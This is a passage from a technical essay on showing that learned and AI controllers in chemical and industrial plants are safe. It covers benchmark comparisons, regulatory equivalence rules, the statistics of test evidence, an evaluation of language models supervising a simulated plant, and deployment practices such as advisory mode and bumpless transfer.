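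| All batches | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) |

The learned controller has a lower overall excursion rate than the old loop, although its rate is higher with each feed. If it ran on the old loop's mix of feeds, its overall rate would rise to 5.6%.

The old loop has no record under some conditions. Its logs, for instance, stop at 2.5 degrees. Suppose a learned controller makes more product by running the tank at 6 degrees. Fifteen years without a leak show that the seals and lining last at 2.5 degrees, but not that they last at 6. Comparing both controllers at 6 degrees in a simulator wouldn't reveal a seal that softens at 5 unless the simulator modeled that softening.

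### Margin creep

Because no test can show that two controllers are exactly equal, a comparison usually allows a small margin. Suppose each new controller may cause accidents up to 5% more often than the one it replaces. After ten replacements, the accident rate may have grown by a factor of

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

so the plant can end up 63% worse even though every replacement passed its test.

If each controller stays in service for fifteen years, as many PID loops do, ten replacements would take 150 years. But engineers might retrain a learned controller every month. If each retraining raised the accident rate by 5%, sixty retrainings in five years would make accidents almost nineteen times as frequent.

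The remedy is to compare every version with the same original benchmark. This requires the owner to keep the old controller's data or a working copy of the controller. The comparison becomes harder as the plant changes, because a record made with the old pump and feed may no longer be a fair benchmark.

### The case for comparison

Supporters of benchmarks can reply that absolute numbers depend on judgement more than they appear to. One company might set a target of one rupture in 10,000 years, while another might reasonably choose 5,000 or 50,000. The estimate that engineers compare with the target may include a conventional figure, such as one operator error in ten, or a wrong assumption, like those a Buncefield analyst could have made about the gauge and the switch.

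A comparison can cancel some of these errors. Suppose a model of the tank underestimates the burst rate by a factor of three for both controllers. Any absolute estimate from that model is wrong, but the ratio between the controllers is right. This helps when engineers know little about the vessel and both controllers put similar demands on it. The advantage disappears if the error affects only one controller, as when a simulator leaves out the seal that softens at 5 degrees.

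Regulators also accept comparisons, and some have doubts about relying on absolute numbers alone. STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, considers purely quantitative arguments unsuitable for showing that an entire transport system is safe, because too many factors interact, but finds them more useful for a single function. The rules for European railways, French public transport and British self-driving vehicles all use benchmarks but add requirements that address many of the weaknesses of a bare comparison.

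### Reference systems on European railways

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* sets out how railway companies should assess significant changes. To show that a risk is acceptable, a company may follow a recognised code of practice, compare the new system with a reference system, or estimate the risk explicitly. An independent body assesses the work but may not dictate which method the company uses.

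A reference system must meet four conditions:

- Experience in use must have shown that its safety is acceptable, so that it would still qualify for approval today.
- Its functions and interfaces must be similar to those of the new system.
- Its operating conditions must be similar.
- Its environment must be similar.

The first condition makes an absolute claim about the benchmark, and the others limit the comparison to similar cases. If the benchmark meets them all, the company may treat the risks from the hazards the benchmark covers as acceptable. Where the new system deviates from the benchmark, the company must show by another accepted method that the new system is at least as safe. If the company can't show this, it must add safety measures.

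The regulation also limits margin creep. A change that the company judges insignificant needs only documentation, so a company could in principle make a large change in small steps. The regulation therefore requires the company, when it assesses a new change, to take into account all recent safety-related changes that it previously judged insignificant. The company must also consider how novel the change is and whether it could go back to the old system, so keeping the old control loop connected as a fallback would count in a learned controller's favour.

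Explicit estimation can use absolute failure rates. If the failure of a technical function could lead directly to an accident that typically kills several people, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous operation. For an accident that typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about once in 1,140 years.

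These rules do not apply to chemical plants, but they would divide the tank's hazards sensibly. If the learned controller only replaced the PID loop, the old installation could serve as the reference for a leaking pipe or a failed pump, but not for a neural network that gives a wrong output at an unusual temperature, because the old installation had no network. The owner would have to assess that hazard separately, and it is probably the one that worries people most.

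### The French rule of global equivalence

Under the GAME principle, French law requires new or modified metros and trams to be at least as safe overall as the existing system or comparable ones. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) explains how to demonstrate this.

The word "globally" allows some trade-offs. A company may compensate for a weaker part of the system with a stronger one or with stricter maintenance. But it may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with a lower risk of individual accidents, such as a tram striking a pedestrian. A similar rule for industrial plants would reject a controller that prevented ten minor upsets a year but caused an occasional rupture.

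STRMTG also excludes the safety gained when people switch from driving to the new tram. Driving is dangerous enough that counting this gain would let each new tram be less safe than existing ones, and STRMTG warns that standards would inevitably fall.

A company may use a reference system only if the system has run for at least two years without an accident or near miss revealing a safety defect. Two such years are weak evidence about an accident that happens once in a century, so the guide's other requirements matter more. The company must identify every gap between the reference system and current technical standards, and close or justify each one. The benchmark therefore becomes stricter as standards improve, which counteracts margin creep. STRMTG adds that matching a system with unsatisfactory safety is not enough to permit operation.

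STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies the rule to automated road transport of passengers and freight. Companies must list every deviation from the reference system and show that none of them lowers safety. They must also analyse each route, since no two routes have the same hazards. Even if they change only one component, they must justify the safety of the whole system. The guide's explanation of "globally" does not repeat the ban on offsetting collective accidents.

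Under both guides, comparison comes second to compliance with existing regulations and technical standards. If neither standards nor an acceptable reference system exists, as often happens with new technology, the company needs a detailed risk analysis, for which STRMTG's *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS* provides a framework. The first learned controller of its kind in a plant would probably be in this position, and its owner could then not rely on a comparison alone, even under an equivalence rule.

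### The careful and competent driver

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the British government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains why this is a higher standard than the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so a vehicle could beat it and still drive worse than an attentive, sober person. England's and Scotland's law reform bodies had considered both the average driver and a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault as possible standards.

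Plant owners can compare a learned controller with the old loop as it actually ran, including the months when its valve was sticking, or with the same loop after an engineer has tuned it well and repaired its valve. The first benchmark is like the average driver, and the second is like the careful and competent driver. A learned controller that beats the old loop's recorded performance may only show that the loop needed maintenance.

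Nobody has measured the accident rate of such a benchmark. The department cites research by Waymo, an American operator of driverless cars, as evidence that these vehicles do better than the average human driver. The research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The department notes that the findings concern a single operator and may not apply to vehicles in Britain. It doesn't give the number of crashes behind the 85%, so the figure has the same weakness as the relative safety rate.

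The draft principles therefore describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and set no numerical targets. The technology trade association techUK supports this approach but asks for further guidance on how to apply the principles (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, 2026).

Two of the ten draft principles address weaknesses of comparisons. According to the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026), any comparison with human drivers should use data from comparable locations and circumstances. Vehicles should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so safer journeys for passengers could not offset injuries to many more cyclists.

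After authorisation, the government must assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year, including how far it is consistent with the principles. A draft United Nations regulation bases its general standard on the same kind of driver, but also requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service and present a structured safety case. If adopted, it should come into force in early 2027. techUK reports that in Britain the department still has to analyse the responses to its consultation, and Parliament must approve the final principles.

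### From a relative claim to an absolute one

A plant owner can turn a comparison into an absolute claim by establishing three things for each kind of accident that matters:

1. A limit L on how often the accident happens under the old controller, with evidence that does not come from the comparison.
2. A comparison for the same accident, under the conditions the new controller will meet and with the operators and protective equipment it will have.
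3. A margin m that the owner measures against one fixed benchmark.

The accident rate under the new controller is then at most

(1 + m) × L

Suppose the old controller causes at most one rupture in 15,000 years and the margin is 5%. The new controller then causes at most one in about 14,300 years, which meets a target of one in 10,000. If the owner instead compared each new version with the one before it, the ninth replacement could miss the target.

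Uncertainty about the two premises adds up. If the owner is 95% confident in the limit and 95% confident in the comparison, they may be justified in being only 90% confident in the conclusion.

A comparison can also hold in every run, not just on average. Suppose the learned controller must always apply at least as much cooling as the old loop would at the same temperature. Under the old loop, a tank that starts cooler stays cooler, so the extra cooling can never leave the tank hotter than the old loop would have, whatever the disturbances.

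The learned controller then stays within every upper temperature limit that the old loop stays within, including its unwritten protection against the warmer feed. The owner still needs an absolute claim about the old loop to know what those limits are. The rule also prevents the learned controller from running the tank hotter to make more product, and because nothing limits how suddenly the controller adds cooling, it could still crack the lining.

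Few owners could support a limit such as one rupture in 15,000 years from operating records alone. They can more easily count how often the old loop sent the tank to its trip point, because this happens far more often than a rupture. If tests show that the learned controller sends the tank there no more often, this count and the trip's probability of failure together give an absolute limit on how often the tank ruptures. The limit holds only if the trip works as well under the learned controller, which may heat the tank faster than the old loop ever did.

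## How much test evidence a safety claim needs

Measuring how often a controller sends the tank to its trip point takes time, and the rarer the claimed failure, the more evidence the claim needs. A year without a failure rules out a controller that fails every week, but one that fails every two years on average still has a 61% chance of getting through its first year without failing.

### The rule of three

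Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, whatever happened in earlier hours. Its chance of running for n hours without a failure is

e^(−λn)

The higher the rate, the luckier a clean record would be. Statisticians usually rule out every rate at which such a record would have a chance of less than 5%. The highest rate that remains is the one for which e^(−λn) equals 0.05, so

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

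If a controller runs for n hours without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n per hour. This is called the rule of three. The lowest rate that an analyst may claim for an ordinary control system is one failure per 100,000 hours, and supporting that claim takes 300,000 hours without a failure. That is 34 years for one unit running continuously, or 125 days for 100 identical units.

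At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 becomes 4.7 at 95% confidence, and testing one unit takes 54 years instead of 34. The rule also works for separate trials, such as demands on a trip. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence when n is large.

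Testing a hundred units can replace 34 years of testing one unit only if their hours cover equally varied conditions. A test that runs from May to early September will not include a frozen cooling line, and a hundred new valves give no evidence about a valve in its tenth year. If all the tanks share a feed supplier, a warm delivery reaches them together, so for that hazard they count more like one tank than a hundred. Testers must also notice every failure, including those that do no damage. A controller that switches the cooling off for a minute at 2 degrees does no damage, but the same fault at 7 degrees could start a runaway.

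The rule also assumes that the controller stays the same. An engineer who retrains it every month collects about 730 hours on each version, enough only to put an upper limit of one failure in 243 hours, or about ten days, on the failure rate. With 100 units, the limit is one in 24,000 hours. To support a claim of one in 100,000 hours, 411 units would have to run for the whole month without a failure, and the engineer would then replace the version they had tested.

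Some evidence about the old version can carry over, but only with an argument that the change did no harm. That argument may be easy to make for a change to one setpoint. Retraining a network can change its output at every temperature, so the argument needs much stronger support, such as an unchanged filter that engineers tested separately.

### The arguments of 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies similar arithmetic to software whose failure can kill. If such software must have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, a copy that just meets this limit would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

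One of the usual shortcuts Butler and Finelli examined is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. But at that rate, the program would meet the aircraft target only after they had removed 23 bugs, and finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years.

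Testing faster than real time helps only if the system is slow. Suppose each test input takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to meet the aircraft target, while one that receives an input once a month would need 16 days. Many process plants are slow, though Butler and Finelli set slow systems aside because engineers don't usually class them as real-time systems. The tank's controller makes one decision a minute, so 300,000 hours contain 18 million decisions. A simulator that takes a tenth of a second for each could run them all in three weeks.

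Redundant software doesn't solve the problem either. If three separately written programs vote, the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. This would be extremely rare if the programs failed independently, but when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. A feasible test also can't establish independence at very low failure rates. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably reveal no joint failure. The same objection applies to using several neural networks trained on the same plant's records.

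Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which describe how evidence should change a person's beliefs. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees a program run for n hours without failing. This observer should give it a probability of

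n/(n + t)

of running for another t hours without a failure. There is therefore an even chance that it lasts as long again. The same observer would be 95% sure that the rate is below 3/n, so in this case the Bayesian and classical answers agree.

Littlewood and Strigini also explained why testing and fixing gives diminishing returns. Frequent faults tend to appear early, so the faults that remain are rarer and harder to find. In one command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

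A supplier's good record is only limited evidence that its next controller will be reliable. If its last ten controllers all met their reliability targets, an observer with no other information should still give the next one a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target.

### Bayesian replies

An engineer usually has other information, such as a proof or long experience with a similar design. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, agree that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. They argue that prior knowledge can greatly reduce that number if the vehicle's design justifies strong expectations of safety. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer supplies only beliefs that evidence supports, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumption about everything else.

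For example, suppose an engineer believes before testing, with probability θ, that the tank's controller fails at a rate of at most g. The engineer wants to claim that the rate is at most r, which is higher than g. The most pessimistic assumption is that a good controller has exactly the rate g, while a bad one has a rate just above r and so is as likely as possible to pass the test by luck. After n failure-free hours, the confidence in the claim is at least

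θe^(−gn) / (θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−rn))

Suppose the tests must show a failure rate no worse than r, 1 in 100,000 hours, and the argument for the design gives a probability θ that the rate is no worse than g, 1 in a million hours. If θ is 0.9, reaching 95% confidence takes 83,000 hours of failure-free testing, or about nine and a half years for one unit, instead of the 34 years required by the rule of three. If θ is only 0.5, it takes 327,000 hours, slightly more than under the rule of three. A weak argument for the design therefore saves no testing, but a well-checked safety filter with its own thermometer might save a great deal.

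*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) concludes that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the most pessimistic assumption depends on what the engineer wants to claim. For example, an assumption that is cautious about the failure rate may not be cautious about the chance of handling the next thousand demands without a failure.

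Failures may also come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce badly misplaced confidence. An industrial controller faces strong correlations because a feed can stay warm or a valve can keep sticking for days.

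In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini said their 1993 paper had not set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although readers often thought it had. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. In such tests, the main doubts concern the test equipment and the program that judges whether each result is correct.

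### A reasoning model above a simulated plant

A recent test of a language model shows how little a perfect score can prove. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested whether a model could take over operators' work when a chemical plant leaves its normal range. Alhazmi works for SABIC, a Saudi chemical company. The test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a common simulation based on a real chemical process, with 41 measurements and 12 adjustable variables.

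The model supervised the basic PI loops (PID without the derivative term). It ran when an alarm sounded and at regular intervals, up to 12 times in a 48-hour episode. Each time, it received a summary of the plant's condition, gave a diagnosis and chose one action. It could change setpoints within limits, switch on protective components that engineers had already built, start an approved procedure, do nothing or shut the plant down. It could not move a valve directly. A validator program checked every proposed action against fixed limits and simulated the effects of many of them six hours ahead.

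Alhazmi used 13 scenarios. In five, the basic controls were sufficient on their own. In another five, reactor pressure rose under the basic controls until an interlock stopped the plant. The other three required a change of product that the basic controls could not follow. Alhazmi ran each scenario three times with different random measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes. An episode counted as a success if the plant ran for the full 48 hours without an interlock trip or a deliberate shutdown.

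| Controller | Successful episodes out of 39 |
|---|---|
| Basic controls | 24 |
| Reference controller, designed by engineers | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 |
| Scripted rule table | 39 |

The main model, Claude Sonnet-5 at high effort, clearly outperformed the basic controls. The observed difference between it and the reference controller was zero, but the 95% confidence interval was plus or minus 9 percentage points, so the data are consistent with the model failing nine more times per hundred episodes than the reference controller.

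The rule table succeeded just as often by applying simple responses to alarms. It could do this because the reference controller consists of the basic controls and two protective components, and both the model and the rule table could switch those components on. The model identified a correct cause in all 15 episodes that the basic controls failed, compared with two for the rule table. Alhazmi counted a diagnosis as correct if any of the model's attempts in an episode was right. Better diagnosis might help with a fault that no existing component can handle, but the scenarios included no such fault.

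The perfect score also leaves out some problems. In the five scenarios where the basic controls had failed, the model fed about 19% less reactant than the reference controller. The four model configurations together intervened in 42 of 60 episodes where the basic controls would have been enough. In one of these, GLM-5.2 caused a trip by treating a harmless disturbance as a serious fault.

Alhazmi also repeated the main model's runs without the validator, and all 39 episodes still succeeded. This suggests the model chose its actions well, but provides little evidence that the validator can stop a bad action. In the three episodes where the other configurations tripped the plant, the validator had approved the sequence of actions that led to the trip.

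Even if the 39 successes were independent, they would leave room for substantial risk. Setting (1 − p)³⁹ to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/39) ≈ 0.074

The model could therefore fail in up to about 7% of such situations. But the three repeats of each scenario differed only in measurement noise, and every scenario that tripped the basic controls did so all three times. If each scenario counts as one trial, the 13 successes are consistent with a failure probability as high as 21%. If only the five scenarios that needed a rescue count, the limit rises to 45%.

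Alhazmi chose the severities so that the reference controller could always succeed, and did not draw the scenarios at random from the problems a plant meets. These percentages therefore do not predict results in an operating plant. Alhazmi claims no integrity level and leaves the shutdown system in place.

### Deciding whether to switch a policy on

Alhazmi tested particular models, whereas Jang and colleagues propose DEPLOY-RL, a rule for deciding whether to approve any newly trained policy. They call the stated range of operating conditions the deployment contract. In their experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were stressed by problems such as sensor noise, delays and drift.

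Each simulated run starts with a score of 1 and loses points for constraint violations, poor worst-case results and slow recovery. A run fails if its score is below 0.8, and a policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of runs drawn from the contract. To predict whether a new policy is unsafe, the program searches for conditions where the policy is close to failing and passes a summary of them to a neural network, which estimates the risk.

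Because this estimate may be too low, the program adds a margin, using a technique called conformal calibration. It applies the network to about 500 other policies whose safety it has measured in fresh simulations. A safe policy gets an error of zero, and an unsafe one gets 1 minus its estimated risk. The program sorts these errors and takes the 451st smallest of 500 as its margin, which corresponds to an error level of 10%. It then decides as follows:

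- It deploys the policy if the estimated risk plus the margin is at most 5%.
- It rejects the policy if the estimated risk alone is above 5%.
- It abstains in all other cases, and the plant stays on its PID or MPC controller.

For example, with a margin of 3%, it would deploy a policy with an estimated risk of 1%, abstain at 4% and reject at 8%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new policy could have been any one of the calibration policies, as if someone had shuffled them all together. The new policy's error then exceeds the margin with a probability of at most 10%. An unsafe policy can pass the test only if its error exceeds the margin, so

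P(the policy is unsafe and the program deploys it) ≤ 0.10

This limit is a share of all the policies that engineers submit, not of the policies the program approves. If the program approved only 20% of submissions, half of the approved policies could be unsafe without exceeding the limit. If fewer than 10% of submissions were unsafe, a program that approved everything would also meet the limit.

In simulations of papermaking and the Tennessee Eastman process, 4.4% of the policies DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. DEPLOY-RL also reached a definite decision more often, in 88.6% of cases compared with 79.8%. Without the option to abstain, its false approvals rose to 16.4%. These are good results for screening, but the 4.4% rate was measured in these simulations and isn't covered by the method's guarantee.

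The results also depend on the chosen stress distribution. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, false approvals rose to 7.2%, and at 30% they reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, so an owner whose feed becomes warmer would need to notice the change and recalibrate.

Exchangeability is also easy to lose. The calibration policies came from 18 training configurations, each run with many random seeds. A policy from a new type of network isn't exchangeable with them, and neither is one that an engineer selected as the best-looking of twenty candidates. Jang and colleagues list such selection among the things that invalidate the guarantee, and they say the guarantee applies only relative to the simulator.

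### Comparison with industrial targets

DEPLOY-RL's threshold is much looser than an industrial failure target. A papermaking run lasts eight hours, so a policy that fails in 5% of runs fails about once every 160 hours. That is more than 600 times the rate of one failure per 100,000 hours. The comparison is rough, because a low score may mean only spoiled paper and the contract may include more stress than normal operation. Still, a policy can pass this screening and be far too unreliable for a safety claim.

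The table gives the failure-free evidence for various claims at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Evidence without a failure |
|---|---|
| A response to an alarm fails at most one time in ten | 29 independent situations |
| The tank's trip fails on at most 0.5% of demands | About 600 demands |
| A protection system's software fails at most once in 10,000 demands | About 30,000 demands |
| A controller fails at most once in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
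| The tank bursts at most once in 20,000 years | 60,000 years |
| An aircraft system fails at most once in a billion hours | About 340,000 years |

Thirty-nine independent and representative successes would be enough to show that the language model responds at least as reliably as HSE usually assumes an operator does, but 13 scenarios are too few. Suppose a plant has five abnormal situations a year and its owner wants at most one trip in ten years. The model may then fail in at most 2% of those situations, and showing that it meets this limit would take about 150 independent successes.

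The limit of one failure in 10,000 demands comes from guidance for Britain's nuclear industry. Littlewood and Strigini cite this guidance as an example of a sensible alternative, which is to design the plant so that nobody has to prove that one program almost never fails. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* also says that testing can put a limit on a program's unsafe failure rate, but in practice not one low enough for avionics.

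Independent protective layers make the tank's target much easier to test, because the owner can test each layer separately instead of running a tank for 60,000 years. Showing that the controller fails at most once in ten years takes 30 tank-years. Showing that alarm responses fail at most one time in ten takes 29 tests, and showing that the trip fails at most one time in 200 takes 600 simulated demands. Multiplying the three limits gives at most one burst in 20,000 years. If each limit has 95% confidence, the owner can be at least 85% confident in the result.

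This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and testing each layer separately can't show that. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs also applies here. Testing the layers together long enough to see rare joint failures would take almost as long as testing the whole tank. So the owner has to use the plant's design and maintenance to argue that the layers fail independently.

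### Rare-event simulation

A simulator can't run the tank for 60,000 years in real time, but it can make rare failures more frequent and then correct for the increase. One way to do this is importance sampling, which safe policy improvement also uses to reweight old records.

Suppose the tank is at 8 degrees with full cooling, and the disturbance is 0.5 in one minute out of ten and zero otherwise. The tank passes 10 degrees within twelve minutes only if the disturbance is 0.5 every time. If the minutes are independent, the probability is

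0.1¹² = 10⁻¹²

An ordinary simulation would need a trillion runs, on average, to produce this once. An engineer can instead set the disturbance to 0.5 in nine minutes out of ten, so that the tank passes 10 degrees in 28% of runs. Each of those runs receives a weight of (0.1/0.9)¹², or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹², because the real disturbance would produce it that much less often. Multiplying 0.28 by this weight gives the real probability of 10⁻¹², which a thousand runs are enough to estimate to within about 10%.

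Another method, called splitting, divides the path to failure into stages. Suppose one run in a hundred takes the tank from normal operation to 8 degrees, one in a hundred of those continues to 9, and one in a hundred of those reaches 10, so the overall probability of failure is one in a million. The program saves the states in which the tank reached 8 degrees and starts many new runs from them, then does the same at 9. With 10,000 runs per stage, about a hundred would reach the next temperature each time, whereas 30,000 ordinary runs would probably produce no failures.

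Both methods save computing time, but their answers depend on the simulator's assumptions. In the importance-sampling example, the engineer assumed that the disturbance is independent from one minute to the next. If it comes from warm deliveries that each last many hours, it is still at its worst in one minute out of ten, but those minutes come in long runs, so the chance of twelve in a row is close to one in ten. The simulation's estimate would then be too low by a factor of about a hundred billion, even though its statistical error was only 10%.

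Doubt about the model can therefore matter more than the simulation's result. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses that rate accidents as extremely improbable are often wrong. Suppose a simulation estimates one failure in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that it omits a fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours. That chance raises the expected failure rate to about one in ten million hours, a hundred times the simulated rate, and further runs of the same simulator can't reduce the expected rate.

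Engineers can test a simulator on events that are frequent enough to observe. If it predicts that the tank reaches 6 degrees once a month and the real tank does so every week, they should not trust its estimate for 10 degrees. Agreement between the simulator and the tank is weaker evidence because, as Butler and Finelli argue, a model that is accurate for moderately rare failures may not be accurate for extremely rare ones. But engineers can still find bad assumptions by checking the tank's ordinary logs. They could see how long the disturbance usually stays at its worst, and a few warm deliveries would be enough to show that the minutes are not independent.

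## How plants run learned controllers in practice

Few owners can prove that a learned controller is safe, and even fewer can wait 34 years to collect enough failure-free hours. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees that come with each family of methods. For model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the plant, it lists "none intrinsic". Engineers who use such a controller usually give it little authority at first and add more in stages.

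### From the simulator to live data

The automation company Yokogawa went through these stages at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. A distillation column there separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. PID loops and more advanced controllers could not hold the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

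Yokogawa (2022) describes how engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained a controller in it by reinforcement learning. They then ran the controller on past operating data to see what it would have done when problems occurred. Finally, they ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. Tests on past data can reveal a foolish instruction, but they can't show how the plant would have responded to it, because the records show only how the plant responded to the operators' valve settings.

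Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator for their trials in a university and a commercial building, so they trained networks on the buildings' records to predict energy use. Early versions made no use of the control settings. The old rule-based controller had kept many settings constant, so a network could predict energy use well from the other measurements alone. Such a network was useless for choosing settings, but this was not apparent from its low prediction error.

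They therefore wrote tests based on what cooling engineers already knew. At one site, for example, two chillers use more power than one when the building needs 200 tons of cooling, but less when it needs 800. The networks' average error on a few dozen such relationships became the main test for releasing a new version. This test can catch a network that has learned nothing about the effects of its actions, but it covers only relationships that somebody thought to include.

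A simulator also has to match the machine. Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, trained a controller for DIII-D, a research tokamak in San Diego that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma (hot, electrically charged gas) in place. The trade publication NS Energy reports that the controller learned in a simulation of the tokamak before it controlled the real one. The company checked the simulation against recorded experiments and a simulator made for DIII-D, because small errors at each step can add up to a large one.

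### Advice before control

Many teams let a learned program give advice before they let it act. At Yokkaichi, operators first typed the proposed valve settings into the control system themselves, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. At Google's data centres, managers first decided whether to follow a program's recommendations for fans and other cooling equipment. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this advisory system cut the cooling systems' energy use by around 40%.

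At Evonik, a German chemical company, operators still review the operating conditions that its models recommend. The models draw on more than a million simulations run in advance and produce recommendations within seconds. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reports that Evonik introduced a dashboard based on one of these models in late 2024, for a column that separates 1-butene. Daily steam use then fell by an average of 6%, and the product stayed within its specification. Evonik is developing a way to transfer the models' results to its control systems automatically.

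Operators can reject bad recommendations, but reviewing recommendations takes work. Gamble and Gao (2018) write in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that Google's operators found the recommendations too laborious to carry out and asked for automatic control. A program that proposes new settings every five minutes produces 288 proposals a day. The tokamak controller has to keep up with a system that performs a few thousand operations a second, so nobody could approve each action.

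A good record in advisory mode may also reflect the operators' judgment more than the controller's. Suppose the tank's operators reject one proposal in twenty, including every one that would have taken the liquid above 7 degrees. The plant's records then contain no violations, but the controller might cause several in its first week without operator review. Engineers should therefore record the rejected proposals too, and simulate what each would have done.

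### Limits on each action

When Google let its program control data-centre cooling directly in 2018, it used two sets of checks. The program discarded actions that violated the operators' limits or that it rated as low-confidence. The data centre's local control system then checked each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. The local check can catch a fault in the remote program, but neither check helps if both use the same wrong limit.

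In the building trials, the program chose 12 settings, such as a chiller's water temperature, which had to be between 40 and 52°F (about 4 and 11°C). Ordinary control loops then tried to reach them. The settings had to satisfy 59 constraints, and the building management system could still change an unsafe setting. Luo and colleagues left the number of running chillers to fixed rules. They also did not let the program choose the order in which the chillers started, because its effects last for weeks.

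The controller at Yokkaichi has more authority because it moves the two valves directly. Yokogawa kept the plant's existing interlocks and emergency shutdown, and the operators had a plan in case the learned controller malfunctioned. These safeguards can protect against the accidents they were designed for, but they won't necessarily stop the controller from spoiling a batch or wearing out a valve.

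An engine test bench needs a different kind of check when engineers don't know the engine's limits in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control* (Bedei, Koch and colleagues, 2025), a controller learned on a real engine while a nearest-neighbour monitor checked its actions. Such a monitor compares a proposed action with the most similar ones on record, and treats it as safe only if those are close enough and turned out well.

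The monitor needs no equation for the plant, but its records must include bad conditions as well as good ones. Suppose the tank is at 6.9 degrees, the learned controller proposes a cooling of 0.7, and the three nearest records come from minutes without a disturbance. In each record the temperature fell slightly, to 6.89, so the monitor approves the action. With the worst disturbance, the same action takes the tank to 7.39, outside its safe set. The tank's safety filter would have required a cooling of 1.09.

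### Returning control without a jump

A plant that can return to its old controller must also do so smoothly. Suppose the learned controller holds the tank at 2 degrees with a cooling of 0.2 and no disturbance. The old loop, still running in the background, wants the tank at zero:

u = 0.3x + I

Here I is the integral term, which grows by 0.01x each minute. After ten hours with x at 2 degrees, I has reached 12, far more than the valve can deliver. If the old loop takes over at that point, it opens the valve fully at once, which could crack the lining.

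Engineers avoid this by making the idle loop follow the active one, a technique called bumpless transfer. Each minute, the program sets

I = (actual cooling) − 0.3x

which is −0.4 in this case. The old loop then starts at a cooling of 0.2 and increases it gradually, by about 0.02 in the first minute.

A smooth handover takes longer, however. If the cooling can rise by 0.1 a minute from 0.2, it takes ten minutes to reach full power. Under the worst disturbance, the tank then stays at or below 7 degrees only if the handover begins at or below about 3.7 degrees. An immediate switch to full cooling can begin at 7 degrees and still keep the tank within that limit. An engineer therefore needs either a larger margin or two ways to hand over, a smooth one for routine use and a sudden one for emergencies.

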